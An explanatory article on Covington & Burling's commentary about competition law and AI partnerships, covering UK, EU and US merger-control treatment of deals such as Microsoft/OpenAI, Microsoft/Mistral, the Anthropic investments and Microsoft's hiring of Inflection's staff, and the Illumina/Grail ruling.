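# Covington &amp; Burling's commentary on competition law and AI partnerships

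## The firm, its authors and the merger rules they write about

Covington & Burling is an international law firm founded in Washington in 1919. Its founders wanted to advise corporations in what they expected to be an era of federal legislation, regulation and taxation. The firm now has over 700 lawyers in Washington. Worldwide, it has more than 1,400 professionals in 14 offices, according to its profile in Best in Brussels (2026), a directory of public affairs firms. It litigates, negotiates deals, defends companies in investigations and lobbies governments. Technology companies are among its main clients, and it publishes notes for them on regulators' actions.

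Some of those notes concern deals between large technology companies and AI developers. Many of these developers build foundation models, which Drake (2023), in a post for the firm, describes as AI models that are trained on large amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. In an AI partnership, a large technology company gives a developer money, computing power or distribution in return for equity, revenue or other rights, without taking the developer over. An acqui-hire is a deal to obtain a company's staff.

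The word "acqui-hire" has shifted in meaning. *Acquihires and Labor Markets*, from the economic consultancy Cornerstone Research, reports on a May 2026 panel at which the lawyer Lucy Chambers described two forms. In the older form, a buyer acquires a whole company for its talent and often winds it down soon afterwards. In what she called a reverse acqui-hire, the buyer hires the key people and takes a non-exclusive licence to the technology, while the company survives. Most recent arguments are about this newer form, which is what "acqui-hire" means below unless otherwise stated.

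In both kinds of deal, nobody has bought a company in the ordinary sense, which raises the awkward question of whether there has been a merger at all. The answer matters for merger control, the rules under which an authority may review, and sometimes block, a deal that combines businesses. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decides the question in the UK, and the European Commission and the national authorities decide it in the EU. In the US, the decision belongs to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ), which share antitrust enforcement.

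### What the firm publishes, and who writes it

Covington's lawyers publish on this subject in the blogs Inside Privacy, Inside Global Tech and Covington Competition, and in longer papers for clients. Only four items deal with AI and competition in any substance: the post of May 2023, a text of September 2024, a client paper of March 2026, and remarks by one partner, Ryan Quillian, on the May 2026 panel. AI deals are a small part of what the competition lawyers write about. Ten posts on the firm's competition blog between December 2025 and August 2026 cover foreign investment screening, state aid, legal privilege, a no-poach agreement among Portuguese football clubs and the competition law of the United Arab Emirates, among other topics, but none is about an AI partnership. An earlier post, which Covington published by spring 2024, covered UK filings for AI acquisitions under the national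 security regime.

Two groups of lawyers write the firm's commentary. The May 2023 post came from the technology regulation side. Lisa Peets co-chairs the firm's Technology and Communications Regulation practice, Marianna Drake works mostly on privacy and AI regulation, and Marty Hansen has a wider practice that includes intellectual property and some competition work. The antitrust practice writes about merger review procedure. *FTC and DOJ Announce Final Rule Reshaping HSR Filing Requirements* (Barnett, O'Connell and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer merger notification form that US agencies had just adopted. Its eight authors include Quillian and another partner, Ross Demain. Demain is also the first author of the March 2026 client paper, *Technology Industry Trends and M&A Outlook in the U.S.* (Demain and Anthony, 2026), which discusses antitrust trends for technology deals. His co-authors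 Scott Anthony and Ingrid Rechtin are partners in California, and the paper does not give their specialities.

These are client notes, which law firms write to tell companies that a rule has changed, or may change, and what they might need to do about it. They are also marketing. Covington labels its blog network "Attorney Advertising", and the antitrust lawyers closed their 2024 post with an offer to "assist companies in complying with these new requirements". The March 2026 paper ends with practical advice, and the first item is to engage antitrust counsel early.

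A client note mostly reports what an authority did and often leaves aside whether the authority was right. This makes it a decent guide to the law on the day of publication but a poor place to look for a theory of competition in AI. It mostly doesn't test claims against evidence and address objections, as scholarship does, or argue for an outcome, as advocacy does. *AI Partnerships and Competition*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, is scholarly advocacy. It argues that AI partnerships have attracted undue antitrust concern on limited evidence of harm. Client notes also go out of date. The 2024 post called the new filing form the most significant change since the US notification regime began in 1976, but a federal court vacated the expanded rules in the first half of 2026, as Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) records.

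### Clients on the public record

Covington (2026) counts more than 275 AI clients in its brochure on AI but names almost none of them. It describes one as a global cloud services provider that wanted an analysis of AI in manufacturing. It advised another, a "leading online services provider", on how EU competition law might apply to dominant firms' use of AI and data analytics. The firm also advised a developer of general-purpose AI models on whether the EU's AI Act covered its services. It is also adding to its deal practice. John Fisher and Tomas Rua, who joined as partners in February 2026, advise technology companies on acquisitions, joint ventures and strategic minority investments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech M&A Lawyers Join Covington & Burling in New York, Palo Alto* (2026).

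The names of the firm's clients come mainly from directories and lobbying records. The 2026/27 profile in Best in Brussels lists Microsoft and Cisco among the key clients of the firm's European policy team. An older, undated profile, Best in Brussels' *About Covington*, lists Microsoft, Meta, Uber and Illumina. Illumina is a gene-sequencing company whose dispute with the European Commission matters for the later history of AI deals. Legal 500's *Covington & Burling LLP* lists Meta among the firm's data protection clients.

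In the US, Shaw (2024) found in *A Corporate Lobbying Firm Is Advising the Harris Transition* that Covington was lobbying for 38 interests besides its work for the Harris campaign. Shaw also reported that the firm was defending Amazon against the FTC. The chip designer Qualcomm was its highest-paying lobbying client that year. *Qualcomm Incorporated*, Congress.wiki's summary of lobbying filings, confirms the relationship and lists patents, export controls and technology policy among the subjects Qualcomm lobbied on.

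Covington first joined the EU transparency register in 2015. It declared lobbying costs of €1 million to €1.25 million for the year to September 2018, and its policy areas included competition and technology. LobbyFacts' *Covington & Burling LLP (Covington)* lists no clients in the firm's entry.

Microsoft and Amazon, which are or have been clients of the firm, have both invested heavily in AI developers and are parties to the best-known AI partnerships. None of these records connects Covington with those partnerships or shows that a client influenced what its lawyers wrote. A company's absence from such lists is weak evidence that it isn't a client, because most legal advice is never made public.

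### Why not simply buy the company?

Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to form partnerships. *AI Partnerships and Competition* points out that a developer needs capital, infrastructure and a way to reach customers. A cloud company can supply all three without owning the developer, which stays independent and can still raise money elsewhere. The cloud company gets a large customer and a share of the upside while risking less than it would in a takeover.

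Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) describes acqui-hires as a common way for large technology firms to get scarce AI talent, often without acquiring the company or triggering formal merger review. Acqui-hiring began as a way to salvage something from failed startups, but technology companies now use it for multibillion-dollar deals, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026).

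Commentators disagree about how much of the appeal lies in avoiding review. Freshfields says that minority stakes, partnerships and hirings may have the effect of reducing or removing the duty to file. The International Center's white paper goes further and says that firms often structure partnerships to avoid the usual thresholds, a notable concession because the paper defends such partnerships. But the parties may also have wanted a structure that avoids a filing for other reasons, and nobody can tell from the contract alone why they chose it.

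### When an authority may review a deal

In all three systems, the tests depend on what the buyer has obtained and how big the deal or the parties are, but the thresholds differ.

In the UK, the CMA can treat a deal as a merger once one company gains material influence over another's policy. This is the lowest of three levels, below control in practice and outright legal control. The CMA normally presumes material influence when a shareholding exceeds 25% of the votes, and may look at anything from 15% upwards. It also considers board representation, financial ties and commercial dependence. The deal must then pass at least one of these size tests, in force since January 2025:

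- The target has UK turnover above £100 million.
- The parties together supply at least 25% of some kind of goods or services in the UK, the deal adds to that share, and at least one of them has UK turnover above £10 million.
- One party already has a 33% share of supply and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has some link to the UK.

The last of these does not require the parties to overlap, and it suits a very large company's investment in a small developer. Notification is generally voluntary, but the CMA can open an investigation on its own initiative. In January 2026 the UK government began consulting on reforms that would narrow some of the jurisdictional thresholds above, as Covington's competition lawyers noted at the time.

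EU merger rules apply only to a "concentration", a deal that brings a lasting change of control by giving the buyer the ability to exercise decisive influence. German law uses the same term but also covers lesser degrees of influence. The deal must also meet one of two turnover tests. Under the main test, the parties must have combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million in the EU. The alternative test has lower thresholds but adds conditions in at least three member states, and it still requires at least two parties to have more than €100 million each in the EU. Under both tests, the rules don't apply if every party earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state.

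Lasting control is a demanding standard. Cooley's *AI Talks* (2025), a presentation by another law firm, cites Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, where a $13 billion investment and the events around the firing and rehiring of OpenAI's chief executive did not amount to lasting control. Many AI partnerships also fall below the revenue thresholds, according to WilmerHale's *AI and EU Merger Control* (2025). WilmerHale cautions that the CMA also has difficulty fitting partnerships and acqui-hires into merger concepts, despite its lower standard.

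US law separates the duty to notify regulators of a deal from their power to challenge it. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires a filing and a waiting period, usually 30 days, before certain acquisitions of voting securities or assets. The main threshold rises most years and has been $133.9 million since February 2026. For deals valued between that figure and $535.5 million, the parties must also meet a size test; above $535.5 million, their size doesn't matter. The duty to file depends little on how much influence the buyer gains, since a small percentage of a very valuable company can be worth more than the threshold. The ruling that Goodwin records concerned what companies must put in the form and did not change these amounts.

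A deal that needs no filing can still be unlawful. The Clayton Act forbids acquisitions of any size that may substantially lessen competition, and the agencies can sue over a deal that did not have to be reported, even after it has closed. Demain and Anthony tell clients that acqui-hires may fall outside the HSR Act, depending on their structure, then note that the DOJ opened an investigation in May 2025 into Google's deal with the chatbot company Character.AI.

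### One deal under three tests

Suppose a cloud company pays $2 billion for new shares carrying 20% of the votes in an AI developer. It also becomes the developer's main supplier of computing power for five years and gets a board observer, who can attend meetings but cannot vote. The cloud company has no veto rights. Its turnover is €100 billion worldwide, including €25 billion in the EU and £6 billion in the UK, where it supplies 40% of cloud infrastructure. The developer has an office in London and turnover of €40 million worldwide, including €8 million in the EU and £3 million in the UK.

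In the US, the companies have to file. The shares are worth $2 billion, about fifteen times the threshold, and at that value the developer's small revenue does not matter. An exemption for passive investors covers only holdings of up to 10% of the votes. The computing contract and the observer do not affect whether the companies have to file, though the agencies would surely ask about them during the review.

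The Commission almost certainly has no jurisdiction. A 20% holder without vetoes can usually be outvoted, and dependence on a supplier amounts to control only in exceptional cases. Even if the Commission found control, the developer's €8 million is far below both the €250 million and €100 million thresholds.

In the UK, the CMA could review the deal if it judged that the cloud company had material influence over the developer. The 20% stake is in the range that the CMA may examine, and the observer and the reliance on one supplier's computing power both strengthen that case. The developer's £3 million turnover is too low for the turnover test, but the cloud company's 40% share and £6 billion turnover satisfy the 33% test, and the London office supplies the UK link. The parties would therefore have to decide whether to notify the deal voluntarily or risk a review.

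Changing the form of the deal, while keeping the same two companies and the same $2 billion, gives the following results.

| Form of the deal | US filing | Review under EU thresholds | UK review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the voting shares | Required | No | Possible |
| Notes that convert into shares later | None until conversion | No | Possible, on a weaker case |
| Hiring the core team, with a non-exclusive licence | Usually none, but disputed | No | Possible, if the team and what comes with it count as a business |
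| Full takeover | Required | No | Yes |

The EU column differs from the others because even a full takeover falls below the Commission's thresholds. The developer's turnover is too low, however the deal is structured. In the US, structure matters because the same money can require a filing or not, depending on whether it is spent on voting securities, notes or hiring. The treatment of hirings is the least settled part of the table. *Reverse acqui-hires may require US notification, FTC official warns* (Kowarski, 2026) reports an FTC official's warning in March 2026 that companies which hire rivals' workers en masse in high-value deals, without filing, could be breaking the HSR Act.

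If the developer's EU turnover grew to €300 million, spread over several countries, a full takeover would need the Commission's approval, but the 20% stake still would not unless it gave the investor control.

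## The UK review of foundation models and the 2024 joint agency statement

Covington's first substantive text on AI and competition was a short post about the review of foundation models that the CMA launched on 4 May 2023. Drake and her co-authors reported that the review would cover competition and barriers to entry in developing the models, the models' effect on competition in other markets, and risks to consumers. The CMA planned to send short information requests to AI labs and leading technology firms, take submissions until 2 June and publish a report in September. The lawyers thought the review could lead to recommendations and guidance on principles for developing the models.

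Covington & Burling's commentary on the review sets it within the UK government's policy of leaving AI to existing regulators, and offers no view on whether the CMA had picked the right problems. It also doesn't mention mergers, investments or partnerships, which took up much of the CMA's work on AI within a year.

### The reports of 2023 and 2024

The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright dates the CMA's first report to 18 September 2023, so the CMA kept to the timetable in Covington's post. In it the CMA proposed a set of principles for the sector. It then met more than 30 interested parties and held a workshop with 45 people from civil society and universities, according to the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024), a technical report of 16 April 2024. The final principles are:

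- **Access:** developers can get data, computing power and expertise without undue restriction.
- **Diversity:** the market sustains different kinds of models and different business models.
- **Choice:** businesses and consumers can decide how to use models and can switch between them.
- **Fair dealing:** firms don't favour their own products or use anti-competitive bundling.
- **Transparency:** users know enough about the benefits and risks.
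- **Accountability:** every firm in the chain takes responsibility for what it controls.

The principles are not binding, so the CMA could only urge companies to follow them. By April 2024 it was more worried than that approach suggests. In a shorter update paper, also called *AI Foundation Models* (2024), it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple or the chip designer Nvidia, and described three risks to competition.

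The first concerns inputs. Suppose a company rents out computing power and also owns a search engine. A developer that rents from it might build something that replaces search. The company could withhold capacity to protect both its own models and its search business. Customers would then have fewer and worse products, probably at higher prices.

Large firms also control many of the products through which models reach users, such as phones, search engines and office software. A firm can preinstall its own model or make a rival's model work badly with its products. If that attracts more users, the firm may also gain data that improves its model, which makes it harder for rivals to catch up.

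Partnerships could strengthen both kinds of power. A large firm might use a stake or a supply contract to neutralise a developer that would otherwise become a rival, or to get a leading model on terms its competitors can't match. The CMA added that some deals might have been structured to avoid merger control. But it accepted that independent developers may need partnerships to succeed, and that it would have to judge each deal on its facts.

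These are mostly arguments about what the firms could do, given their positions and incentives, rather than findings that a firm had done it. To test the partnership risk, the CMA said it would use merger control more, partly to find out which partnerships the rules covered. Cooley's *UK Antitrust Enforcer Outlines Growing Concerns for AI Foundation Model Markets* (2024) told clients to expect markedly more activity, and Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review Into AI Foundation Models* (2024) also summarised the new papers. Covington does not seem to have published a note on them, although Drake and her co-authors had promised regular updates on AI policy.

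### The merger inquiries

The CMA had begun looking at AI partnerships as possible mergers before it published the April paper. It invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023. On 29 February 2024 it asked Microsoft about its deal with the French developer Mistral, which the companies had announced three days earlier. Fortune (2024) reported that in April the CMA was also looking at Amazon's investment in Anthropic and Microsoft's deal with Inflection. The CMA turned to Google's partnership with Anthropic in the summer.

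None of the four partnerships reached a review of its effects on competition.

| Partnership | Decision | Material influence? | Why the CMA stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No | No material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | The deal failed the UK size tests |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | No move from influence to control |

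Microsoft's partnership with Mistral was the easiest case on its facts. Microsoft put €15 million into bonds that could convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares, and it got no board seat or veto. Mistral also agreed to use Microsoft's cloud and to sell its models there. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA asked whether those contracts made Mistral so dependent on Microsoft that Microsoft could influence its commercial policy. Exclusivity, or a right to approve how Mistral sold its technology, would suggest it could. But Microsoft supplied only a modest part of Mistral's computing power, and Mistral also sold its models through Amazon and others.

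The test matters beyond Mistral because, as Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* points out, a supply contract could satisfy it without any shareholding. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* criticised the test as so vague that it cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer. The criticism has some merit, because the CMA gave no figure for how much dependence is too much, and it removed the companies' actual shares of computing supply from the published decisions, so other companies can't work out a figure.

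Amazon's investment in Anthropic was far larger, at $4 billion in notes convertible into non-voting shares. Amazon became Anthropic's primary cloud provider and gained the right to advise its management on significant business issues. The CMA said in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that rights like these could contribute to material influence, but it did not decide whether they did. Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold then in force, and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied at least 25%.

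That result might not hold today. Amazon's cloud business could well bring it within the 33% size test, which took effect a few months later. The CMA would then have to answer the question about influence.

Google held non-voting shares and convertible notes in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power, and had consultation rights under a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of that letter only in April 2024, through the Amazon inquiry. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) still found no material influence. Google had no votes or board seat, and other investors held the same or similar consultation rights. Anthropic also appeared to have arranged its suppliers to avoid depending on any one of them. The companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact, but most of it was technical, and the CMA found no sign of Anthropic deferring to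 Google.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft had invested over $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, including $10 billion in January 2023. It had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property and had for years been the company's only supplier of computing power. Its formal rights over OpenAI's management were much weaker. It could not appoint a director, and a non-profit controlled the company.

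The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains why this worried the authority. Customers in a CMA survey considered OpenAI's models the best available. If Microsoft could restrict access to them, rival cloud and software companies would find it harder to compete in markets where Microsoft was already strong. OpenAI was also a potentially important customer for sellers of the specialised computing power that AI needs.

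Microsoft acknowledged during the investigation that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. If the CMA had acted then, it could have treated this as the change of control that a merger requires. But the CMA has only four months to refer a completed deal for in-depth investigation, starting from completion or from when it is told the material facts, whichever is later. It saw no reason to investigate in 2019 because the sector was young and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In February 2023, Microsoft sent the CMA a note about its new agreement, and the CMA again decided not to investigate because it thought Microsoft's influence had not changed.

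The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft had moved up a level to de facto control, meaning that it could determine OpenAI's policy and not just affect it, for example by vetoing proposals. The CMA concedes that there is no bright line between the two levels.

The CMA opened its investigation because of events in November 2023 that looked from outside as if Microsoft controlled OpenAI. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. Microsoft hired him two days later and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom had threatened to leave. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would change.

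The documents showed that Microsoft's influence was more limited. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal and little direct contact with the board afterwards. The CMA thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it also gave weight to the role of OpenAI's staff and executives. Microsoft had a say in the new board through Altman, but not a decisive one.

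The CMA then looked at how the partnership worked over a longer period:

- **Money:** Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence. But in October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from a group of investors, including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia as well as Microsoft, and it obtained a $4.4 billion credit facility from banks.
- **Computing power:** control of supply let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI. In January 2025 the companies relaxed the exclusivity. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal on new capacity and remained the only supplier for the service through which outside developers use OpenAI's models.
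- **Intellectual property and sales:** in 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. A deal with Apple did, apparently with Microsoft content to let it happen.

OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it. But in September 2024 it made a new submission about Microsoft's position regarding five critical inputs, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. The published text leaves out most of the details.

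The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence but could not determine OpenAI's policy. It relied particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing power, which the companies had announced only six weeks before the decision. An earlier decision might therefore have been closer, though the missing passages make it hard to say by how much. The CMA also stressed that it had not found the partnership free of competition concerns.

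The CMA's official case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), shows that the formal inquiry began on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day, but Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) reports about 14 months of scrutiny before that. Silicon UK's *CMA Drops Microsoft's OpenAI Probe Amid Government Growth Focus* (2025) discussed the decision alongside the government's pressure for economic growth. The government did apply that pressure, but the CMA's published reasons concern control of OpenAI.

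Covington's 2023 post correctly forecast that the review would produce a September report and a set of principles. But a company that relied on the post alone would have expected guidance, and might have been surprised when the CMA asked for its contracts and internal emails. I don't think the lawyers deserve much blame for this, because the CMA itself had decided three months before the post not to investigate Microsoft and OpenAI, and did not publish that fact until 2025. The CMA ordered no changes to any of the four partnerships, so what companies mainly got from the process was its guidance and reasoning.

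### The joint statement of July 2024

While the CMA was still examining the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships, it set out a shared position with the European Commission, the DOJ and the FTC. The four agencies' heads of competition enforcement signed the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* on 23 July (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024).

The three risks the agencies named are similar to those the CMA identified in April. A few companies might control chips, computing power, data and expertise; firms that were already powerful might extend their power into AI; and partnerships and investments might make both problems worse. The agencies also warned that if only a few AI companies buy content, writers and publishers may have to accept low prices.

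The principles are fair dealing, interoperability and choice. Interoperability means that AI products and their inputs work together, so customers can combine products from different suppliers. On choice, the authorities said they would check that investments and partnerships did not sidestep merger enforcement or give established firms undue influence over newcomers.

The statement is not binding. The signatories kept their decisions "sovereign and independent" and did not agree on a common definition of a merger, a joint procedure or a deadline, so the three systems could still treat the same deal differently. A week after the statement, the CMA invited comments on Google and Anthropic, but it had already written to Google in June, so the statement cannot explain that case.

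Covington does not seem to have commented on the statement. Its US technology update for that quarter lists other FTC actions on AI but not this one. The simplest explanation is that the statement did not change any rule clients had to follow. The omission is not evidence of what the firm's lawyers thought of the statement.

### Stakes in several developers at once

Merger control can miss some of the ways these partnerships may weaken competition. The CMA looked at each pair of companies separately and asked whether the investor could influence the developer. But an investor may weaken competition without influencing the developer. Google makes its own models and also gains when Anthropic does well, so it has a little less reason to take customers from Anthropic. Amazon is in a similar position. Nvidia and Microsoft have each invested in both Mistral and OpenAI. Each stake may be harmless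 by itself, but together they leave a few companies with an interest in most of their potential rivals.

The Google decision shows that the existing test does little to address concerns about overlapping stakes. The CMA treated Amazon's investment in Anthropic as a reason to think that Google had less influence over the company. That makes sense for judging who can control Anthropic, but for someone worried about overlapping stakes, a second large competitor among the investors makes the problem worse.

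The usual reply is that these deals create competitors. Neowin's *Microsoft's partnership with AI startup Mistral avoids probe by UK's CMA* quotes Microsoft as saying after the Mistral decision that "investment and partnership are essential to new players in the AI economy". Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying so, but the CMA had made much the same point in April 2024. Anthropic, for example, took money and computing power from two companies that compete with it, and by the time of the Google decision it had one of the leading families of models.

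I find the reply convincing against a general ban on such investments. It does less to show that the terms are harmless, since a developer could get the same money with weaker exclusivity or fewer consultation rights. We would need to know whether overlapping investors compete less hard on price or quality to settle this, but the four decisions contain no finding on it because the CMA never reached that question. A market investigation is probably the better tool because it can consider a whole sector at once. In its cloud investigation, the CMA provisionally found in January 2025 that partnerships with AI developers may play an important role in competition for specialised computing power.

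### UK policy in 2025 and 2026

The UK government has since moved to make the CMA's merger powers more predictable. The law firm Linklaters notes that the CMA revised its guidance on jurisdiction in October 2025. In January 2026, the government opened the consultation that Covington's competition lawyers reported. The Department for Business and Trade's *Refining our competition regime* presents the reforms as a way to support economic growth.

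Two proposed reforms are relevant to AI partnerships. The CMA can currently use almost any measure to calculate a share of supply. According to A&O Shearman, the reform would limit it to value, cost, price, quantity, capacity or number of workers. The government would also give the CMA an exhaustive list of factors for deciding whether a company has material influence or de facto control.

The second change may matter less than it sounds. Davis Polk points out that the factors would stay the same, and they are broad. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Macfarlanes warned that one of them, access to confidential strategic information, could catch passive investors who only want to know how a company is doing. It concluded that the CMA would still have had grounds for its AI partnership inquiries. The limits on share of supply would not have changed the Amazon result either, since the CMA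 tried various measures and none produced a 25% share.

Gordons' *CMA Responds to DBT's Consultation on Refining the UK's Competition Regime* (2026) reports that the CMA supported most of the proposals, including a single-stage review to replace the present market studies and investigations. But McDonald's *DBT's consultation on Refining our Competition Regime*, the response from the consumer group Which?, found that several proposals lacked supporting evidence. By the second quarter of 2026, the government had confirmed that merger notification would stay voluntary but was still considering the new limits on jurisdiction, according to Akin's *Q2 2026* (2026).

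Other powers have meanwhile become more important. In April 2024 the CMA said it was ready to use new consumer powers against unfair practices in AI markets. Those powers, which cover consumer law in general, are now in regular use. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) lists six investigations that the CMA opened between April and October 2026, including one into Microsoft. The UK has also ordered Google to improve the attribution of sources in AI search and to let publishers opt out, according to a headline on NewsNow's *Competition and Markets Authority news*. That order deals with a route to market, the second of the risks in the CMA's 2024 paper, and it did not require anyone to decide whether a partnership was a merger.

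## Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff and the limits of EU merger review

In the four partnerships that the CMA examined, each developer kept its own staff and products. Microsoft's deal with Inflection went further, although Microsoft bought no shares. Inflection, a US start-up founded in 2022, had trained a large language model and launched a chatbot called Pi. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind, took charge of a new unit called Microsoft AI.

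Microsoft also offered jobs to most of Inflection's other employees, and most of Inflection's staff of about 70 moved to Microsoft. Microsoft took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, so Inflection could keep using it. Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) says that Inflection reportedly waived any legal claims over the hirings. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection $650 million, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Hiring Of Inflection AI Staff Does Not Meet EU Merger Thresholds* (2024).

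Inflection survived as a much smaller company with a less ambitious plan. It turned from its own chatbot to an "AI studio" business, which adapts models for corporate customers.

### Why the Commission saw a merger

A buyer can get lasting control of a business by taking its assets instead of its shares. The Commission therefore looked at what had moved to Microsoft and concluded that the deal included everything needed to transfer Inflection's position in two markets, foundation models and chatbots. Inflection had also announced that it was moving into a different activity. In the Commission's view, the agreements had changed the market's structure and amounted to a concentration.

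Microsoft disagreed, telling Reuters that hiring talent promotes competition and should not count as a merger. The Commission's reasoning depended on the combination of the team, the licence and Inflection's change of business, so it doesn't imply that every hiring counts. Hiring three engineers, for example, would be a very different case.

Inflection's turnover was far below the EU thresholds, so the Commission could review the deal only if member states asked it to. Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets them refer a concentration that affects trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition in the state making the request. One state's request is enough, and seven states made requests. The Commission considered the deal a merger, so these requests allowed it to review the deal for the time being.

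### The Illumina/Grail judgment

On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Article 22 in a case about cancer tests. Three days later, Ysewyn and Cogoni (2024) explained the judgment for Covington's clients in *ECJ decides that EU Member States cannot refer below-threshold transactions*. Johan Ysewyn co-chairs the firm's competition practice, and Alessandro Cogoni is an associate in it.

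Illumina agreed in September 2020 to buy Grail, which develops blood tests to detect cancer early. Grail had no revenue in the EU, so the deal met neither the EU thresholds nor those of any member state. After a complaint, the Commission changed its policy and invited national authorities to refer the deal anyway. France did so, and Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined the request. The Commission later prohibited the acquisition and fined both companies for closing it during the investigation.

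The companies argued that a national authority cannot refer a deal that it has no power to review itself. The EU's General Court rejected this, but the Court of Justice agreed with the companies. It accepted that the wording of Article 22, which speaks of "any" concentration, favours the Commission when read literally. The provision's history and its place in the Regulation led the court to a narrower reading, with two purposes:

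- Member states that had no merger control of their own could ask the Commission to review a deal that might distort competition there. This was the original reason for the provision, then known as the "Dutch clause".
- When companies had notified a deal in several member states, the Commission could take it over, which would spare them parallel reviews.

Neither purpose covers a deal like Grail. The Commission argued more broadly that thresholds based on turnover miss some harmful deals, particularly purchases of start-ups that have little revenue yet, and that Article 22 could correct this. The court accepted that such thresholds cannot catch everything. But it held that Article 22 was not meant to fix them, because companies must be able to predict whether they need approval, and that EU legislators have to close any gaps.

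Crowell & Moring's *One Year After Illumina/Grail* (2025) describes the ruling in much the same way, so the post seems reliable on the main point. However, the post wrongly says that the Commission appealed against a judgment it had won. It also doesn't state that a state without any merger control can still make referrals, which applies only to Luxembourg.

Ysewyn, one of the post's two authors, advised the winning side, Illumina, on its acquisition of Grail. His biography beneath the post mentions this, but the text doesn't. The post is nevertheless restrained. It gives the Commission's reasons for wanting to review such deals and warns clients that they still face risks.

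The post does not discuss Inflection, although the judgment ended the Commission's review of that deal within days. None of the seven states had jurisdiction under its own law, and all withdrew their requests. On 18 September the Commission announced that it would take no decision. It repeated in a press release that the deal was a concentration, but that statement was not a ruling, and no EU court has tested it.

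### The British and German outcomes

On 4 September 2024, a day after the judgment in Luxembourg, the CMA found that it did have jurisdiction to review the same hirings and the associated agreements as a merger. It cleared them without conditions at the first stage of review because it had no competition concerns.

Germany's Federal Cartel Office took up the case after the Commission dropped it. The office considered the hirings together with the licence and financing agreements, and concluded on 29 November that Microsoft had in effect taken over Inflection, which made the deal a concentration under German law. Inflection's German turnover was too low for the ordinary thresholds, but Germany can also review a deal if the price exceeds €400 million and the target has substantial operations in Germany.

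Microsoft had paid enough to meet the value threshold for German merger review, but Inflection also needed substantial operations in Germany. The Federal Cartel Office judged those operations by the number of people in Germany who used Pi, Inflection's chatbot, found too few, and closed the case.

| Authority | A merger? | Power to review it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | Yes | Yes | Cleared without conditions |
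| European Commission | Yes | No, once the referrals fell away | No decision |
| Federal Cartel Office | Yes | No, too little activity in Germany | Case closed |

The three authorities agreed on the point that Microsoft disputed. But only the CMA went on to assess whether the deal harmed competition.

A law firm's note on LexBlog explains that the German decision was also a change of direction. In 2017 the office prohibited the ticketing company CTS Eventim from buying Four Artists, a booking agency. Most of the agency's staff later moved to an Eventim subsidiary, and the office did not act. After Inflection, the office's president, Andreas Mundt, suggested lowering the €400 million threshold to €300 million. He also wanted to count a target's possible future activities in Germany, which might have mattered for a chatbot that had only recently launched.

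### How Covington's forecasts turned out

Ysewyn and Cogoni expected any change to the EU thresholds to take a long time, since it would need legislation and difficult negotiations with member states. More than two years later, the Commission has rewritten its merger guidance but still has not changed the Regulation. The competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said, "We don't change the regulation, but we evolve in the way we read it" (Agence Europe, *European Commission to submit revised merger control guidelines for consultation*, 2026).

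The Commission adopted the new guidelines on 7 December 2026, and they will apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027. They include the first guidance on "killer acquisitions", in which a buyer may want to shut down a product that a rival is developing. They also create an "Innovation Shield" for unproblematic deals that involve research projects and innovative start-ups, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). The guidelines cover how the Commission assesses a deal once it has jurisdiction, so a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection would still fall below the thresholds.

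The post also warned that reopening the Regulation would revive old arguments about national industrial champions. The Regulation was not reopened, but those arguments returned anyway. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, presented the guidelines as a way for European companies to become "global champions".

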